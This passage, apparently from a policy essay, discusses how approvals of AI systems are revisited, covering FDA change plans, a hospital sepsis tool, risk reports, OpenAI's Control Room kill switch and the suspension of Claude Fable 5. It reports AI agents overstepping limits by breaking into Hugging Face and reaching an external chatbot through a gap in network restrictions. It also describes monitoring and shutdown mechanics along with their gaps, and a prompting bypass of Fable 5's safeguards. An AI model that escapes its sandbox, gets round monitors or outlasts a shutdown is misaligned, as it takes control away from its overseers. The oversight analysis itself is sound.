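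The FDA's guidance on AI devices, finalised in December 2024, divides a plan into three parts. The manufacturer first describes the changes it intends to make. It then sets out a protocol for making them, which covers the data it will use, how it will retrain and test the model, and how it will tell users about updates. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

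For the sepsis tool, the manufacturer might plan to retrain the model every six months on recent records. It would release the new version only if it caught at least as many cases as the old one in every age group and gave no more false warnings. A plan can cover new sources of input, such as another company's heart monitor, but not a new intended use. The FDA advises manufacturers to list a limited number of specific changes that they can test. A general promise to improve the algorithm would not qualify. If an update fails the protocol's tests, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan.

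The FDA approves both the device and a procedure for changing it. This works when the manufacturer can foresee what will need to change, as it can with retraining. It does not help with the surprises Collingridge had in mind, and it relies on the manufacturer to test its own updates.

### When managers allocate beds by score

During a bad winter, the hospital's managers start using the sepsis tool's output to manage beds. They might count the warnings on each ward to forecast demand, or compare patients' scores to decide who gets the last intensive-care bed. The tool's purpose statement excluded the second use.

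| | Forecasting how many beds a ward needs | Choosing which patient gets a bed |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably no new assessment, as long as the forecast does not affect individual patients | The hospital must stop, or the new use must go through an assessment, possibly with the hospital as provider. |
| EU data protection law | Probably compatible, especially if managers see only totals | Doubtful. The hospital must apply the five factors, update its impact assessment and tell patients first. |
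| FDA | Probably outside its authority, since US law does not treat software for administrative support as a medical device | The manufacturer needs a new authorisation before offering this use, and a change plan cannot cover it. |

The AI Act is less clear than the table suggests about whether the hospital becomes a provider. A substantial modification is a change to the system, and managers who only read the score on a screen have not changed it. The rule about changing a system's purpose does not cover the sepsis tool, because the tool was already high-risk. On a strict reading, the hospital has only broken its duty to follow the instructions. If its engineers feed the scores into a program that ranks patients, the case for treating the hospital as a provider is much stronger. EU medical device law fills part of the gap, because anyone who changes a device's intended purpose takes on the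 manufacturer's obligations.

Under data protection law, the close link between detecting sepsis and allocating beds counts in the hospital's favour, since both are part of patient care. The sensitivity of the data counts against it, as does the risk that a patient with a low score might be refused a bed. If staff nearly always follow the ranking, the GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions also apply. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

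The American rules restrict the hospital least. The FDA regulates manufacturers and generally leaves clinicians free to use an authorised device for other purposes. The manufacturer could not advertise the tool for allocating beds, but the hospital could keep using it that way unless another law prohibited it or its insurers objected.

There is also a medical reason to stop. The tool warns only about patients not yet being treated for sepsis. The sickest may already be on antibiotics, so they would have no current warning and would fall to the bottom of the list. A new assessment would probably find this quickly, because the first thing to test is whether the score measures need for a bed. But none of the three regimes requires the hospital to show that its beds go to the right patients more often than before. A hospital run by the US federal government would have to state an expected benefit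 under memorandum M-25-21.

### Reviews by the calendar

A change of purpose cannot serve as the trigger for a general-purpose model, so some developers review their models at regular intervals.

In February 2026, Anthropic committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, says the reports will include the company's reasoning on whether a model's benefits to the world justify the risks of training or deploying it. The reports are therefore among the few company documents that reconsider the whole original judgement, not only the tests.

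A new model can arrive and reach the public between two Risk Reports. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and released Fable 5 nine weeks later. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on LessWrong, objects to this timing, though it accepts that Anthropic also publishes other information about its models. Anthropic publishes off-cycle updates about the risks of individual models, and it refined its approach to them in May. But the reports do not block a release. If one showed that a model was too dangerous, Anthropic would face pressure to withdraw it but would still have to decide whether to do so.

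OpenAI has a similar duty under the EU's Code of Practice, which requires companies to send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. They must report sooner if something undermines their reasons for judging the risk acceptable. Companies can skip a six-monthly update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed, or if they will release a more capable model within a month. The first exception is too broad, because people can start using an unchanged model for something different, as many ChatGPT users did.

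### OpenAI's pauses and the Control Room

In July 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models on its research computers in any job that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It fairly soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed the jobs one by one. Some could restart under the new controls, while others needed further changes. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest training run on hold.

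The review found that OpenAI had not monitored every job in which a model used tools. It had concentrated on its staff's use of frontier models and on the largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, but the break-in came from an evaluation. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators, which examine the full record of the model's actions.

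OpenAI announced that it planned to restart the largest run once smaller training runs had given it more evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards. It did not say what results would be enough. Outsiders could see that the run resumed on 28 August, but they could not check the decision against a standard set in advance.

In September the new system failed at a different point. A research model reached an external chatbot through a gap in the internet restrictions on its training environment. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the monitor detected this and a person acknowledged the alert. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused some of its training, evaluation and other work in which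 its most capable models used tools.

OpenAI's answer was the Control Room, which it announced on 9 November. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. A researcher who starts a job gets an identification number for it from the Control Room. If the job involves agents, it must also be linked to an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough.
2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends the number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
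3. The engine checks with the Control Room that the job still has permission.
4. If a monitor or a researcher orders a stop, the Control Room marks the job as terminated and the engine refuses all its later requests.

OpenAI says that every job stops making progress within 35 seconds of the Control Room receiving the order. The delay exists because the engine briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the number of requests. If the Control Room fails, the engine refuses every request. OpenAI put the check in the engine because researchers constantly rewrite their jobs' code, and a safeguard there could easily disappear.

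This is a sound design, but the 35 seconds begin only after somebody decides to stop the job. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors finding something, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. A dangerous job could therefore run for an hour under the rules, which is still less than half as long as in September. Part of the confusion in September was about whether to stop at all, which a faster switch does not resolve.

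CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that the research process may keep running after it loses access to the model. A program that an agent has written and started might therefore continue. OpenAI has not published independent test results, or figures on how often it has used the switch or had false alarms. The Control Room covers only research, because OpenAI already has central controls for taking down the models it serves to customers.

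### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of Glasswing partners. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department, and describes it as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

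Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. The government had not ordered it to shut them down for Americans.

The government cited national security, but its letter gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The specific reason, which became clear later, was that Amazon's researchers had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. Prompted this way, the model identified several software flaws and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government described its source only as a trusted partner. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identified the partner as Amazon, and Anthropic confirmed that Amazon's report had led to the order.

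The bypass is the better-supported reason for the June order, although Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon may have made officials less patient. Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* points out that the order came during that dispute, in which a judge had already found signs of retaliation. But nothing published so far connects the dispute with the order, and the administration also asked OpenAI, which had no such dispute, to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners.

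Anthropic disputed how serious the bypass was. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models had found the same flaws and that all eight models Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. If so, the bypass added almost no risk. Anthropic also said that its filters deliberately block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that Amazon's method had bypassed only this margin. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, but anyone with access to the other models and Amazon's report could repeat it.

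Commerce allowed Mythos 5 back for selected US organisations on 26 June. On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the controls, it lifted them for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 returned to customers the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's method in over 99% of cases and sends blocked requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The filter also interrupts ordinary programming more often. According to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models.

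Officials had some reason to act before they had complete evidence. Fable 5 was the same underlying model as one that could exploit software better than nearly any human expert, and few customers can have depended on it after three days. But the order fit the problem badly. It targeted people by nationality, although an American could have used the same bypass, and it stopped people from using Fable 5 to translate or write letters. The remedy Anthropic and the government eventually agreed on affected only security requests and some programming. Sending all security requests to the weaker model from the first day would have been a less drastic way to buy time.

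Nobody had agreed beforehand how bad a bypass must be to justify a suspension. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily people can find it. Amazon's bypass would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. Governments could adopt or improve the scale to decide when a suspension is justified, though the companies designing it have an interest in setting a high threshold.

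### Why reversing is harder than approving

The decision to release Fable 5 was easy to revise because the model had been public for only three days. A Mondaq article still warned companies to search their internal tools for connections to it, since some software switches to the newest version automatically. After three years, a company might no longer have staff who could do the work without the model. Kolt and colleagues argue that the case for strong intervention can weaken with time even as the evidence improves. Border closures, for example, are much more effective before a disease has spread, when officials know less about it.

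An organisation's dependence on an AI tool is a legitimate reason to hesitate before withdrawing it. Money already spent on the tool is not, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose the sepsis tool is worth 1.2 units a year to the hospital, and hourly checks by nurses would be worth 1.5. Hiring and training the nurses again would have a one-time cost of 0.6 units.

| Period considered | Keep the tool | Return to nurses |
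|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Two years | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Three years | 3.6 | 3.9 |

The table leaves out what the hospital originally paid for the tool, because it can't recover that money whichever option it chooses. The table includes the cost of switching, which over one year is a good reason to keep the tool. But a hospital that decides each year by looking only at that year's budget will keep the worse option forever. It should compare the options over the time it expects to use them.

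The people involved also make reversal harder. A manager who approved a system may have to admit a mistake to withdraw it. Users who lose a system complain at once, as they did when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, but people harmed by a system may not know it was involved.

If a developer discovers a dangerous ability in a model whose weights it has already published, it can only stop distributing the model, warn people and help them prepare. The only decision it can still revise is whether to publish the next version.

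### Expiry dates, review dates and the burden of proof

One remedy is to let an approval expire unless someone renews it. This suits emergency measures. If New York had put an end date on the fraud-detection tool it adopted in 2020, officials would have had to defend the tool in public instead of quietly making it permanent.

Expiry works badly when many people depend on the system and few people are qualified to review it. Under the EU's 2017 law on medical devices, older devices needed new certificates by a fixed deadline. Assessors could not keep up, hospitals faced shortages, and in 2023 legislators extended the deadline for many devices to the end of 2027 or 2028. Deadlines put less pressure on people who expect them to be extended. From the 1970s, dozens of American states passed "sunset" laws that would close public agencies unless legislators renewed them. Several states later dropped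 these laws because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few agencies.

Fixed review dates are milder, since the system continues unless the reviewer objects. Their main advantage is that they catch gradual change. A sepsis tool can become a way of judging doctors without any single event marking the shift, so a rule triggered by incidents may never apply. A review date would not have helped with Fable 5, where the problem appeared within three days, so an organisation needs both dates and event-based triggers. Scheduled reviews can also become a formality, especially if the same team approves its own work every six months.

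The third remedy puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. Its effect depends on how often the evidence is inconclusive. For example, a reviewer might assess 100 systems, ten of which do more harm than good. Suppose the evidence is clear and correct for 40 systems, including four harmful ones, and inconclusive for the other 60, including six harmful ones. Those 60 all continue if critics must prove harm, but all stop if operators must prove benefit. Stopping them shuts down 54 good systems along with the six harmful ones, which is worthwhile only if the average harmful system does more than nine times as much harm as the average good one does good.

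The best argument for the rule is that it also leads operators to collect better evidence. The operator usually holds the data, and one that knows from the start that it must show a benefit after two years will record how things stood before it switched the system on. If this reduced the unclear cases from 60 to 20, the reviewer would lose only 18 good systems instead of 54. The burden of proof should therefore fall on operators where a failure could do great harm and the system is new enough to measure properly. Applying the rule to a meeting-notes tool would waste effort.

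A reasonable plan for the sepsis tool would combine a review after one year and every two years after that with an immediate review if missed cases exceed a set limit or managers propose a new use. At the first review, the hospital would have to show that the tool had led to earlier treatment. The hospital would also keep enough nurses trained in hourly checks to be able to turn the tool off. This training costs money every year, but without it the hospital could not withdraw the tool in practice.

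### The cost to investment

One objection is that nobody will invest in a system if a regulator, a board or a critic can reopen its approval at any time. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, in a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes a moderate version of this objection. It questions whether governments should intervene in releases at all, and says that any intervention should at least follow a predictable process, with standards that companies know in advance. Otherwise, it expects intervention to delay innovation and lose the public's trust. It also warns that large companies could capture the process, so that only a few models get through.

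Investors accept the risk of withdrawal in other industries. Drug companies, for example, spend heavily on products that the FDA can take off the market. But the size of the risk matters. Suppose a company invests $10 million in a product that earns $4 million a year for five years, or $20 million in all. If there is a 10% chance at the start of each year that the product is permanently withdrawn, the expected revenue is about $14.7 million, and the investment still makes sense. At 30% a year, the expected revenue is about $7.8 million, and the company should not invest. The break-even point is about 22% a year.

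A company can also lower the probability of a withdrawal if it knows what would lead to one. The objection is therefore strong when decisions can be reopened without stated grounds, but much weaker when everyone knows the dates and reasons for reopening them from the start. A rule could limit the grounds to new evidence of harm, a change in the system, a change in its purpose, or a scheduled review. Nobody could then force a new decision merely because they disagreed with the original one. FDA change plans give manufacturers further certainty by letting them know which improvements they can make without a new application.

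Regulators can also reduce the harm from a mistaken decision by restricting one function before they withdraw a whole product, and by giving customers notice when the danger allows it. Both measures would have helped Fable 5's users. Small companies would still be worse off than large ones, because an 18-day suspension that costs Anthropic some revenue could bankrupt a firm with one product. Fast appeals would help small companies more than weakening regulators' power to suspend products, since most of their loss comes from waiting.
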